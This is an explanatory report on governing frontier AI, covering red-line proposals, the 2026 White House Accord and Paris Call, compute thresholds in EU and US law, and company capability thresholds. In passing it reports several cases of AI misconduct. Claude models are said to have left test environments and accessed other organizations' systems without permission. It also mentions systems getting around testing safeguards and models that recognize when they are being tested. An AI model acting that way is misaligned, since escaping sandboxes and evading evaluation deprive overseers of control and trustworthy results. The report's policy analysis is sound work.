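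### Cheating, speed and a moving target

In the climate games, the computer counted every chip. A developer could train a forbidden model in a secret data center, and its rivals might not find out for months. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, calculated how much of this an agreement between two equal powers could survive. They give each side a value of 1 for keeping the agreement and assume that any cheating, once discovered, sets off a race. Cheating does not pay as long as

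*U* × (1 − *p*) × *q* < 1

where *U* is the value of winning the race, *p* the chance that the race ends in catastrophe and *q* the chance that whoever cheated first wins it. If winning is worth 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 10%, the agreement holds as long as the cheater's chance of winning is below 74%. Monitoring can therefore be imperfect if it catches cheating before the cheater has built up a large lead. If winning is worth 2, however, the limit falls to 56%, which leaves little room for delay. At the original value of 1.5, a risk of catastrophe above one third would make cheating unprofitable even for a side that was sure to win.

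These figures assume that losing the race is as bad as a catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie point out that states would probably rather be conquered by people than destroyed by AI. If so, states have less reason to fear a race and more reason to cheat than the formula implies.

AI developers also have less time to build trust. Players in Dannenberg and colleagues' climate game could start with small contributions and see how the others responded over ten rounds in which nothing else changed. If the length of tasks AI models can complete keeps doubling every four months and negotiators take a year to agree on a limit, models will by then handle tasks eight times as long as when the talks began.

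The danger threshold may also move during that time. Tests can help developers keep track of it, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that tests are of little use to a developer who would lose too much by stopping at the threshold. A student in the climate game was finished after contributing enough chips, but developers would have to keep testing and adjusting their limit, and they could disagree over each adjustment.

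### What makes cooperation on AI easier

Nearly 200 governments take part in climate negotiations, while a handful of companies in two countries build most of the leading AI models. Roussel and colleagues justify using only two players by pointing out that few states have the necessary computing power and talent. Having fewer developers makes it easier to notice and respond when one breaks an agreement. In Armstrong and colleagues' race, with the values used in the table, reducing the number of hostile teams from five to two cuts the chance of disaster from 60% to zero if nobody knows how capable the teams are.

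A few factories make the most advanced AI chips, so inspectors could start there. Aarne and Petrie propose tamper-resistant processors that could show what a chip has been used for or block forbidden uses. International inspectors would watch the factories and test a random sample of finished devices. Testing one in a thousand devices would give them a 63% chance of catching at least one from a batch of a thousand compromised devices.

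AI development in a few large data centers is much easier to watch than greenhouse gas emissions from millions of cars, farms and power stations. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect that better algorithms and hardware will eventually let developers advance AI without large data centers, so this advantage may not last.

An AI catastrophe could kill the executives and politicians who decided how fast to develop AI, whereas the worst effects of today's emissions will come after most current leaders have left office. Some executives already say they would slow down if others did. Fudenberg and Koh recount that in January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he replied. Amodei agreed that such a pause would be better for the world but said an enforceable agreement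 would be very hard to reach.

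## Political red lines and international declarations

The 2-degree limit that governments endorsed at Copenhagen in 2009 goes back to the 1970s, when the economist William Nordhaus pointed out that warming of more than 2 or 3 degrees would take the climate outside the range of the last few hundred thousand years. European Union governments made 2 degrees their goal in 1996. The number was round and familiar, though nobody had found a danger threshold there. Small island states wanted a lower limit because they feared that rising seas would flood them before warming reached 2 degrees. In the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments promised to keep warming "well below" 2 degrees and to try for 1.5.

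The 1.5-degree limit worked well as a focal point, since nearly every government accepted it, but it bound almost none of them. Under the Paris Agreement each country chooses its own emission cuts, and the committee that oversees compliance has no power to punish. The United States has left the agreement twice. The World Meteorological Organization found that 2024 was the first calendar year more than 1.5 degrees warmer than the late nineteenth century, and no country was penalized. One such year does not breach the limit, which refers to an average over decades. The UN Environment Programme estimated in 2025 that existing policies would lead to about 2.8 degrees of warming this century, down from its estimate of 3 to 3.5 degrees when governments signed the agreement. The targets may have done some good, though solar panels and batteries also became much cheaper in those years.

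People who want to ban AI models with certain abilities usually call such bans red lines. A red line would apply to every developer in the same way, so it would avoid one weakness of the 2-degree temperature limit. That limit doesn't specify how much Norway or India must cut emissions, so governments have to divide up the cuts, and they have argued about the shares since setting the limit.

### The scientists' lists

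In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for the second of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). DailyAI's *Western, Chinese scientists draw AI development 'red lines'* names Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao among them, all winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), they proposed five limits. No AI system should:

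- be able to make copies or better versions of itself unless people have expressly agreed to this and helped
- take actions that unduly increase its own power
- substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction
- be able to carry out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious financial losses or similar harm
- be able to keep misleading its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines.

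The last line protects the other four, because a system that could fool its testers could cross any of them unnoticed.

The scientists wanted governments to register models and training runs above certain levels of compute or capability, but gave no figures. Developers would have to show in advance that their systems would not cross the red lines. Countries would keep their access to global markets only if international auditors found that they met a common standard. This would make staying out expensive, as the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions do. The scientists presented the list of red lines to senior Chinese officials. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* reports that the officials were enthusiastic, but no treaty followed.

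In September 2025, two nonprofits, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the UN General Assembly. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award and 11 former heads of state and ministers. Some signers work for companies that the red lines would bind, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jason Clinton, who heads information security at Anthropic. They signed as individuals, so their signatures don't commit their employers. The Chinese developer Z.ai signed as an organization.

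The signers ask governments to agree on red lines, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. Governments had not done so by early December 2026. The organizers listed more modest next steps: a UN resolution inviting negotiations by the end of the year, or a statement by a group of ministers launching them.

The organizers of the Global Call don't endorse any particular red line, but they give examples of two kinds. One kind restricts what people do with AI. It would bar governments from letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons or using it for mass surveillance. The other kind restricts the systems themselves. It would bar developers from building AI that can replicate itself without permission or that people could not immediately switch off after losing control of it, and from deploying AI that helps people make weapons of mass destruction. Only the second kind sets a point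 at which developers must stop. Mass surveillance may be wrong however capable the AI is, so banning it does little to keep anyone below a danger threshold.

### What governments and companies have signed

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence dates from September 29, 2026, when Donald Trump signed it together with leaders of six American companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of controls and audits that companies training and deploying frontier models should set up:

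1. Internal controls to monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and in use. They should cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats.
2. An internal team to check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator to check the controls again.
4. An independent committee of the company's board of directors to oversee the other three and receive their reports.

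A board that follows these steps may learn a lot about its company's controls, but not when to stop, because the accord sets no level of capability or risk at which a company must do so. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) adds that companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private. Rivals would then learn little from the audits, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's model both firms pace themselves because each can see and respond to what the other does.

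Trump called the accord "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility for safety. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which could in time produce a shared limit, though only for American companies. Within days, Trump had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (*Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, The Star, 2026), despite a proposal for the two countries to warn each other about dangerous AI incidents.

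Other governments wanted more. Eight days before the accord, the President of Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which cited recent AI systems that had got around testing safeguards. According to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026), the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission supported mandatory testing and perhaps an international oversight body.

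The Paris Call of November 9 is softer, but companies signed it as well as governments. In the text, which the Government of the Netherlands published as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers promise to support independent testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". They also promise to disclose known risks and to build ways of shutting their models down, including during training. Governments and companies together promise to develop a common framework for evaluating models, publish results that are not sensitive, and warn one another about serious incidents.

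Published versions of the Paris declaration differ in their signers and wording. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway, the Netherlands and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. The Dutch list, published a day later, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omits one of the companies, Sakana AI. The Canadian text names transparency, incident reporting and risk management as areas where governments urgently need results. The Dutch text and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) add "verification". Canada may simply have posted an earlier draft, but the discrepancy over verification is still awkward.

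The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call, although the US Treasury Secretary joined the discussions (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). CeSIA, which helps run the campaign for red lines, complained that the Call lacks effective means of enforcement.

On November 23 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported. A week later Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact". According to a statement from his office, the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) had reported on the day of the Paris meeting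 that London wanted to take AI norms to the G20. Because the United States and China are both members, agreement there will be harder to reach but more useful if it comes.

The strictest proposal is an American bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Congress has not passed it. In November, Casar made a narrower ban a priority for the next Congress. That ban would cover only recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.

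| Proposal | Measurable line | Who would check | Cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing statement | Five prohibitions without figures | National regulators and international auditors | Loss of market access for countries with weak rules |
| Global Call | Examples only | National regulators and an international body | Penalties under national law |
| White House Accord | None | Company teams, outside auditors and board committees | None stated |
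| Paris Call | None | National authorities and independent evaluators | None stated |
| UN Secretary-General's call | None so far | An independent overseer, not yet designed | Undecided |
| Manchester Compact | None so far | Independent checkers, not yet chosen | Undecided |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A list of forbidden traits | Probably the new department | Prosecution or other penalties under US law |

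Scientists, campaigners and two members of Congress have proposed red lines, but none of these proposals is binding yet. The two documents that governments or companies have signed set no red lines.

A rule deters a self-interested developer when

chance of getting caught × penalty > gain from crossing the line

If the chance of getting caught is one in four, the penalty has to be more than four times the gain to deter a violation. Better audits raise the chance of getting caught, but they deter nobody if there is no penalty. A company that breaks a public promise may lose customers or staff, or provoke the law it was hoping to avoid. Those risks may be enough to make companies hire an auditor, but they are much less likely to stop one from releasing a model worth billions of dollars.

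### Do red lines stand out?

Advocates of red lines hope that countries will converge on them because such lines are simple. Schelling gave the classic example in *Arms and Influence* (1966). Two armies that want to limit poison gas could agree to use it only against soldiers, or only in defense. If they cannot negotiate, neither knows which of these rules the other has in mind, but both can arrive at "no gas" on their own because it is so simple.

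The closest thing to "no gas" in AI is the rule that humans must control nuclear weapons. The United States and China agreed on it in 2024. But neither country gave up much by agreeing, and the rule doesn't limit how capable AI can become.

A total ban on self-improvement looks just as simple, but it may be too late for one, because AI already seems to be speeding up AI research at Anthropic. Both the Beijing scientists and the organizers of the Global Call therefore make an exception for self-improvement that humans have explicitly approved. Like armies trying to agree on *some* gas instead of none, governments would then have to settle details, such as whether an approval covers one training run or a whole year of research, and whether a human has approved a thousand AI-written changes if an engineer accepts them without reading them. Casar's narrower ban would raise the same questions.

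The lists also put similar-sounding lines in different places. An article published by the World Economic Forum (2025) gives a third set of examples.

| Source | Line on self-copying | Line on hacking |
|---|---|---|
| IDAIS | Able to copy or improve itself without human approval and help | Able to carry out attacks by itself that cause serious financial loss or similar harm |
| World Economic Forum | Unauthorized self-replication | Breaking into computer systems |
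| Global Call | Able to replicate or significantly improve itself without authorization | Uncontrolled release of AI agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure |

The red lines on self-copying are fairly similar, but those on hacking differ widely. Mascellino reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models got onto the internet from test environments and accessed other organizations' systems without permission. Those models seem to have crossed a red line under the World Economic Forum's wording. Under the Beijing wording, it depends on whether they could have caused serious losses. They probably crossed no line under the Global Call's wording, unless they could also have disrupted critical infrastructure and the escape counts as a release. If governments had adopted "no hacking" as a red line without settling the details, Anthropic and its rivals could have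 disagreed in good faith about whether anyone had crossed it.

Some of these rules forbid actions, such as the Beijing scientists' rule on power-seeking. Others forbid capabilities, such as their rule on cyberattacks, which a system can violate without ever having carried out an attack.

A forbidden act is usually easy to recognize, but only after it has happened. That is good enough for harms that people can repair. But if a model has copied itself onto computers around the world, finding the first copy doesn't remove the others. Rivals may also learn of a violation months after the developer does, if at all.

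Inspectors can look for a forbidden ability before a model is released, but they need a test and a passing score. Suppose that in an uplift study 10% of novices complete a step in making a weapon with the ordinary internet, and 20% complete it with the model's help. Negotiators would have to decide whether that is a "substantial" increase, and whether a rise from 1% to 2% would also count. Their answers would set a capability threshold, with the usual disagreements about where it should be. They would also have to trust the test, even though Bengio and colleagues found that models increasingly recognize when someone is testing them.

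### Lessons from weapons treaties

Weapons treaties are the strongest evidence that governments can hold to red lines. The organizers of the Global Call point out that the United States and the Soviet Union both joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1970) and the Biological Weapons Convention (1975) during the Cold War. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention (1997) have since overseen the destruction of all the chemical weapons that members had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes.

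The success of these treaties depended greatly on who checked compliance. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, most countries promise never to build a bomb. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency track nuclear material and treat eight kilograms of plutonium as enough for a possible weapon. The ban on bombs works because inspectors can check material against that threshold long before a country builds one.

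The Biological Weapons Convention has an equally simple prohibition but no inspectors. After joining, the Soviet Union secretly ran the largest biological weapons program in history. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and the government blamed contaminated meat. Russia did not admit to the program until 1992, 17 years after the convention took effect. Everyone had understood what the convention prohibited, but for most of that time other countries could not prove that anyone was violating it.

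AI falls somewhere between the two. A trained model fits on a few disks, so it would be about as hard for an inspector to find as a vial of germs, but the data centers that train the largest models are much easier to find.

Campaigners also cite the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997, which middle-sized countries pushed through although the United States, Russia and China never joined. Every country that gives up landmines makes some places safer, whatever the others do. The precedent is less encouraging for AI, because a group of countries that gave up dangerous AI without the United States or China would leave nearly all of the leading developers free to continue. The group's best chance of influencing those developers would be to refuse to buy their models, as the Beijing scientists suggested.

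### Objections and replies

Critics say that words like "unduly" and "substantially" could permit almost anything, while a broad definition could prohibit too much. The magazine *Reason* argued in November 2026 that the Sanders and Casar bill would criminalize AI that people already use. The organizers of the Global Call reply that scientists and diplomats should work out the definitions together. They add that participants in six workshops across five countries independently raised the same six concerns, including weapons of mass destruction, offensive hacking and loss of control. This is modest evidence, because the same campaign convened the workshops, and people who share these concerns may still disagree about where to draw each line. Many laws begin with vague terms, such as "reasonable care", that courts make precise one case at a time, but after an irreversible catastrophe there could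 be no later cases.

Weak declarations sometimes grow into strong treaties, which is the best reply to the complaint that nobody can enforce the current declarations on AI. In the Vienna Convention of 1985, governments promised to protect the ozone layer but accepted no limits on the chemicals that damage it. Two years later they agreed on limits and trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol. But the UN climate convention of 1992 also began without binding limits, and more than thirty years later countries still set their own. The ozone negotiators had an easier job because industry could replace the harmful chemicals at a fairly low cost, whereas AI developers have no substitute for a more capable model.

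Some critics suspect that the leading companies want rules to keep out competitors. Sacks accused Anthropic in October 2025 of spreading fear to get regulation that would favor it, a year before he welcomed the accord that Anthropic signed. A ban on dangerous abilities should stop the strongest developers first, which is a fair answer to part of the charge. Hugging Face and Mistral AI, which are known for sharing models that anyone can download and change, also signed the Paris Call. But audits cost small companies more in proportion to their income, and if everyone has to stop at the same line, those already close to it keep most of their lead.

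A red line drawn just above the best American models would be a problem for cooperation as well as for fairness. China's leaders could see it as a request to stay in second place, and would have little reason to accept it unless they got something in return. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that is far enough behind may race even when the leader would rather pause. The IDAIS scientists wanted any agreement to share the benefits of advanced AI broadly, which would make second place easier to accept.

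## Training-compute thresholds in law

European and American lawmakers have written thresholds into law for the amount of computation used to train a model. Unlike a red line on hacking, these thresholds don't require governments to agree on what counts as hacking. Computation is not dangerous in itself, but developers know roughly how much they will use before they start training, and outsiders can check the figure by counting chips.

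### What happens above the line

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is about as capable as the most advanced models and therefore poses a "systemic risk". The European Commission's *Article 51*, which includes amendments up to July 27, 2026, still has the original threshold.

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. The developer must also test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The European Parliament's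 *AI Act* (2025) reports that the Commission has not yet requested formal technical standards for these models and refers developers to a code of practice instead.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) requires every developer of such a model to publish a short report when releasing it and to tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must send the state a summary of any catastrophic risks they have assessed from using their models internally.

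New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but objected that it lacked "adequate specificity". In March 2026 she signed amendments that bring it closer to California's law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The original act covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*, and used spending on compute to decide which developers had to comply. The amendments replaced the spending test with California's threshold of $500 million in revenue (National Law Review, *New York's RAISE Act*, 2026). The law firm Davis Polk lists the main duties as filing disclosures, publishing risk management documents and reporting safety incidents.

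Both states took their threshold of 10²⁶ operations from an executive order that President Joe Biden signed in October 2023, when no known model had been trained with that much compute. The order required companies planning a training run that large to notify the federal government, explain how they would protect the model from theft, and share the results of safety tests. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

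The state laws may not last either. In December 2025 Trump told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft House bill that would override such laws for three years.

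None of these laws forbids training a model, however large. A developer that crosses a threshold must do some testing and paperwork, and going far beyond it adds little more, because a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP carries the same duties as one just above 10²⁶. The fines are for neglecting those duties. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could lose €600 million in Europe, whereas California's fines stop at $1 million per violation, much less than a large training run costs. The Commission's power to keep a model off the European market comes closest to a prohibition, but a developer could still train the model and use it elsewhere.

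The laws may do more to reduce secrecy. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can keep pacing only if each learns soon enough that the other has started to race. The EU and California laws, however, direct the early information to governments. California keeps summaries about internal use confidential, and rivals see a developer's public report only when the developer releases the model. A regulator might therefore learn of a secret lead months before the competitors who would have responded to it.

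### Compute, capabilities or risk

A law could base its threshold on something more closely tied to the danger than training compute. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares three possibilities.

| What the line measures | Main strength | Main weakness | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Easy to measure and to forecast before training | A very rough guide to risk | Choosing which models to examine |
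| Capabilities | A better guide to risk, and testable | Leaves out who will use the model and how well society can defend itself | Deciding when a model needs more safeguards |
| Estimated risk | Measures the harm people want to avoid | Estimates are unreliable | Helping to set the capability thresholds |

A developer can estimate training compute from the design of the model:

compute ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

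*N* is the number of parameters (adjustable values inside the model) that the model uses for each token, or piece of text. *D* is the number of tokens in its training. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission, tests this formula on Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The result is 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, only about 6% less than that of a much more detailed calculation.

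Someone who does not know the model's design can estimate its training compute by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the time they ran. For example, 30,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second, working at 40% of full speed for 100 days, perform just over 10²⁶ operations. This estimate usually agrees with one based on the design to within a factor of two. That is accurate enough to spot a developer who reports a tenth of the true figure, but not to settle a dispute about a model close to the threshold.

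Checking is harder if a developer doesn't report a training run or splits it among several cloud companies. Erben and colleagues suggest making cloud companies identify their largest customers, as banks must do to prevent money laundering. But about three quarters of data centers are outside Europe, so the EU would need other governments' help.

Thresholds based on estimated risk have the opposite problem. British nuclear regulators consider a plant unacceptable if it exposes a member of the public to a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per year. Suppose a government set the same limit for an AI model, and one group of experts put the risk at 1 in 1,000 while another put it at 1 in 100,000. The limit would be clear, but nobody could tell whether the model exceeded it. Koessler and colleagues point out that developers would also have a motive to produce low estimates.

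One proposal is for governments or companies to first decide how much risk is acceptable, then work out which capabilities would push risk above that level, and test models for those capabilities. This still requires a risk estimate, but people can debate the estimate before a company has a finished model it wants to sell.

### Why a round number helps

Nobody has discovered a danger threshold at 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP. Erben and colleagues think the EU probably chose its number to cover the most advanced models of the time. A round number can still be a focal point, however it was chosen. A negotiator who proposes 7 × 10²⁵ has to explain why the limit should not be 6 × 10²⁵ or 8 × 10²⁵, and each side will prefer whichever figure suits its own next model. 10²⁶ is harder to haggle over because the next equally simple number is ten times larger or smaller.

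Preferring a round number doesn't determine which power of ten to use, and the choice affects which models are covered. Llama 3.1 is above the EU's threshold but below California's. Precedent can help with the choice. Biden's order made 10²⁶ the familiar number in the United States, and under California's law, the officials who review its definitions must follow any federal definition that suits the law's purposes. Erben and colleagues recommend that the EU also move to 10²⁶, which would give all three laws the same number.

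### How the line erodes

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. If a capability first takes *C*₀ FLOP and the requirement halves every *h* months, then after *t* months it takes

*C* = *C*₀ × 2^(−*t*/*h*)

Suppose training a model with a dangerous capability at first takes slightly more than 10²⁶ FLOP, just enough to fall under California's law. If the compute needed halves every year, it drops to about 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP after three years. A developer could then train such a model with about an eighth of the compute that triggers any duties in California.

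The real rate is probably higher. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance at predicting text had halved about every eight months since 2012, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 14 months. Their data end in 2023. METR found that capabilities at Anthropic are now advancing about twice as fast as before, which suggests that a halving time of four months is possible, although METR was not measuring efficiency alone.

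| Halving time | Compute needed after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Time until it falls below the EU's line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 5 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.25 × 10²⁵ | 40 months |
| 8 months | 3.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.25 × 10²⁵ | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | 27 months |
| 4 months | 1.25 × 10²⁵ | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 2.0 × 10²³ | 13 months |

Even a law that banned training above 10²⁶ FLOP would therefore only slow the growth of capabilities. The compute behind notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024, or about 2.2 doublings. Halving the compute needed for a given capability every eight months is equivalent to another 1.5 doublings a year. A developer at the limit could still improve efficiency but not add compute, so it would advance by 1.5 doublings a year instead of 3.7. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, it would be pacing at about 40% of full speed. It might advance more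 slowly than that if being unable to run very large experiments led it to find fewer efficiencies. Whether the pace was slow enough would depend on how fast safety research advanced.

### What the count leaves out

Training compute best predicts log-perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. It predicts performance on a single task, such as planning a cyberattack, much less accurately, and newer ways of improving models have further weakened the link between compute and task performance.

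After a model has learned to predict text, developers can train it with reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good answers. This can greatly improve particular skills with relatively little compute. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek used only about 20% of the compute for its reasoning model R1 on this stage. California's law counts reinforcement learning toward a model's total training compute, but two models with the same total can still have very different abilities.

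A model can also do better by reasoning for longer before it answers. A model the size of Llama 3.1 uses about 8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP to write 10,000 tokens of reasoning, less than a ten-billionth of California's threshold. This compute doesn't count toward the threshold, because training has already finished. A model that is harmless when it answers at once could therefore be dangerous if a user pays for a week of reasoning.

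Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's outputs, makes the compute count even harder to interpret. Suppose a company spends 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP training a large model, then uses its answers to train a smaller one with 50 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. By the formula above, training the smaller model takes 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below both the European and Californian thresholds, even if the model has learned most of the large model's dangerous skills. California's definition includes later changes to an existing model but doesn't mention the compute used to train a separate model that supplies the answers. A law could add the large model's training compute to the total, but the small model's developer may not know that figure if the large model belongs to a competitor.

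### Can lawmakers repair it?

The simplest fix is to update the threshold. The AI Act requires the Commission to do this when necessary, and California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes by January 1, 2027, and every year after that. Erben and colleagues suggest reviewing the EU threshold twice a year.

Erben and colleagues disagree with many critics of compute thresholds about whether to raise or lower them. A threshold should fall as training becomes more efficient if its purpose is to catch every model with a certain dangerous capability, but rise as developers build larger models if its purpose is to examine only the leading ones. Because regulators have limited staff, Erben and colleagues prefer the second purpose and would aim for the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Their forecasts of how many models would pass 10²⁵ FLOP by dates up to August 2026 ranged from 25 to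 about 2,000.

Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany also wanted a higher threshold, to spare their own companies some of the burden. By April 2026 the Commission still hadn't committed to a change, although dozens of models were about to cross the threshold (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*).

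Another proposal would automatically set the threshold at a tenth of the largest known training run. This would keep attention on the leading models, but it would not limit a race, because the threshold would rise for all developers whenever one of them trained a larger model. Frequent revisions of any kind also weaken the threshold as a focal point, because each gives developers a chance to lobby for a number just above their next model. A schedule announced years ahead would avoid some of this lobbying, but lawmakers would have to guess how quickly training will become more efficient.

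Lawmakers can also add criteria other than compute. The European Commission may designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP as posing a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of models above that threshold. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* reproduces the factors the Commission must consider, which include the number of parameters and the quality or size of the training data. Such designations could bring a powerful distilled model under the law. But developers can calculate their compute in advance, while they and their rivals can only guess what the Commission will decide.

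The revenue test in California and New York is easier to apply, and it exempts small companies from the heaviest duties, even if they build a dangerous model. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller developers might one day pose catastrophic risks and that the state might then need another law.

Koessler and colleagues would keep the compute threshold but use it only as a first filter. If it catches a harmless model, the result is some unnecessary testing, and European developers can try to show that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk. Missing a dangerous model is a more serious mistake, so the filter needs something like the Commission's power to designate models that fall below the threshold. Somebody must then decide whether the models it catches are too dangerous to release. California leaves most of that decision to large developers, who must publish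 their own capability thresholds and explain how they will test for them.

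## Capability thresholds in company safety policies

The capability thresholds that California makes large developers publish began as voluntary promises. Anthropic released the first set in September 2023 in its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind in May 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework. That same month, sixteen companies, including Meta, Microsoft and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a government summit in Seoul.

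Each of the sixteen signers agreed to publish such a framework and to set its own thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable unless the company reduced them. The companies were to choose these thresholds "with input from trusted actors" (Newman, Raman and colleagues, *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, 2025). Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds.

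In an if-then commitment, a company describes a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and tests each new model for signs of it. If the ability appears, the company adds safeguards or holds the model back until they are in place. People who disagree about how soon a danger will arrive can still agree on what to do when it does, and nobody has to give up anything until then.

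Because tests can miss dangerous capabilities, the companies planned to act before a model reached the threshold. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold margin in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. Anthropic dropped that figure in October 2024 because nobody knew how to measure the margin reliably. Google instead sets an alert level below each threshold. In early 2025 its Gemini 2.5 Pro model passed the alert level for cyberattacks, and Google sped up work on safeguards because a revised model might reach the threshold within months. Newman and colleagues welcomed the disclosure but found it "chilling" that Google alone had defined the threshold and would judge whether a model had crossed it.

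### Similar dangers, different lines

The table paraphrases Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework. All three companies have thresholds for biological weapons and for AI that automates AI research.

| Company | Biological weapons | Automated AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and deploy, a weapon that could do catastrophic damage. A second line covers models that can replace scarce world-leading experts in developing new weapons. | Could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation |
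| OpenAI | *High:* gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. *Critical:* lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a regulated or new one without human help. | *High:* is worth as much as a strong mid-career engineer assisting every researcher. *Critical:* is a superhuman research scientist, or cuts the time between model generations to a fifth of what it was in 2024, for several months. |
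| Google DeepMind | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add severe expected harm | Speeds up AI progress well beyond historical rates, or could automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost |

A model that helps a novice grow a dangerous microbe but not spread it might cross OpenAI's High threshold, which covers creating a threat, but not Anthropic's first threshold, which covers both creating and deploying one. The companies also use different baselines. OpenAI compares a model with the tools people had in 2021, while Anthropic, in its threshold for new weapons, uses the best AI models of 2023.

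The promised responses differ even more. If a model reaches OpenAI's Critical level in biology, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified good enough safeguards. If a model crosses Anthropic's line for new weapons, Anthropic will extend its existing protections to more kinds of use and advise policymakers on how to detect the threat, but it does not promise to halt development.

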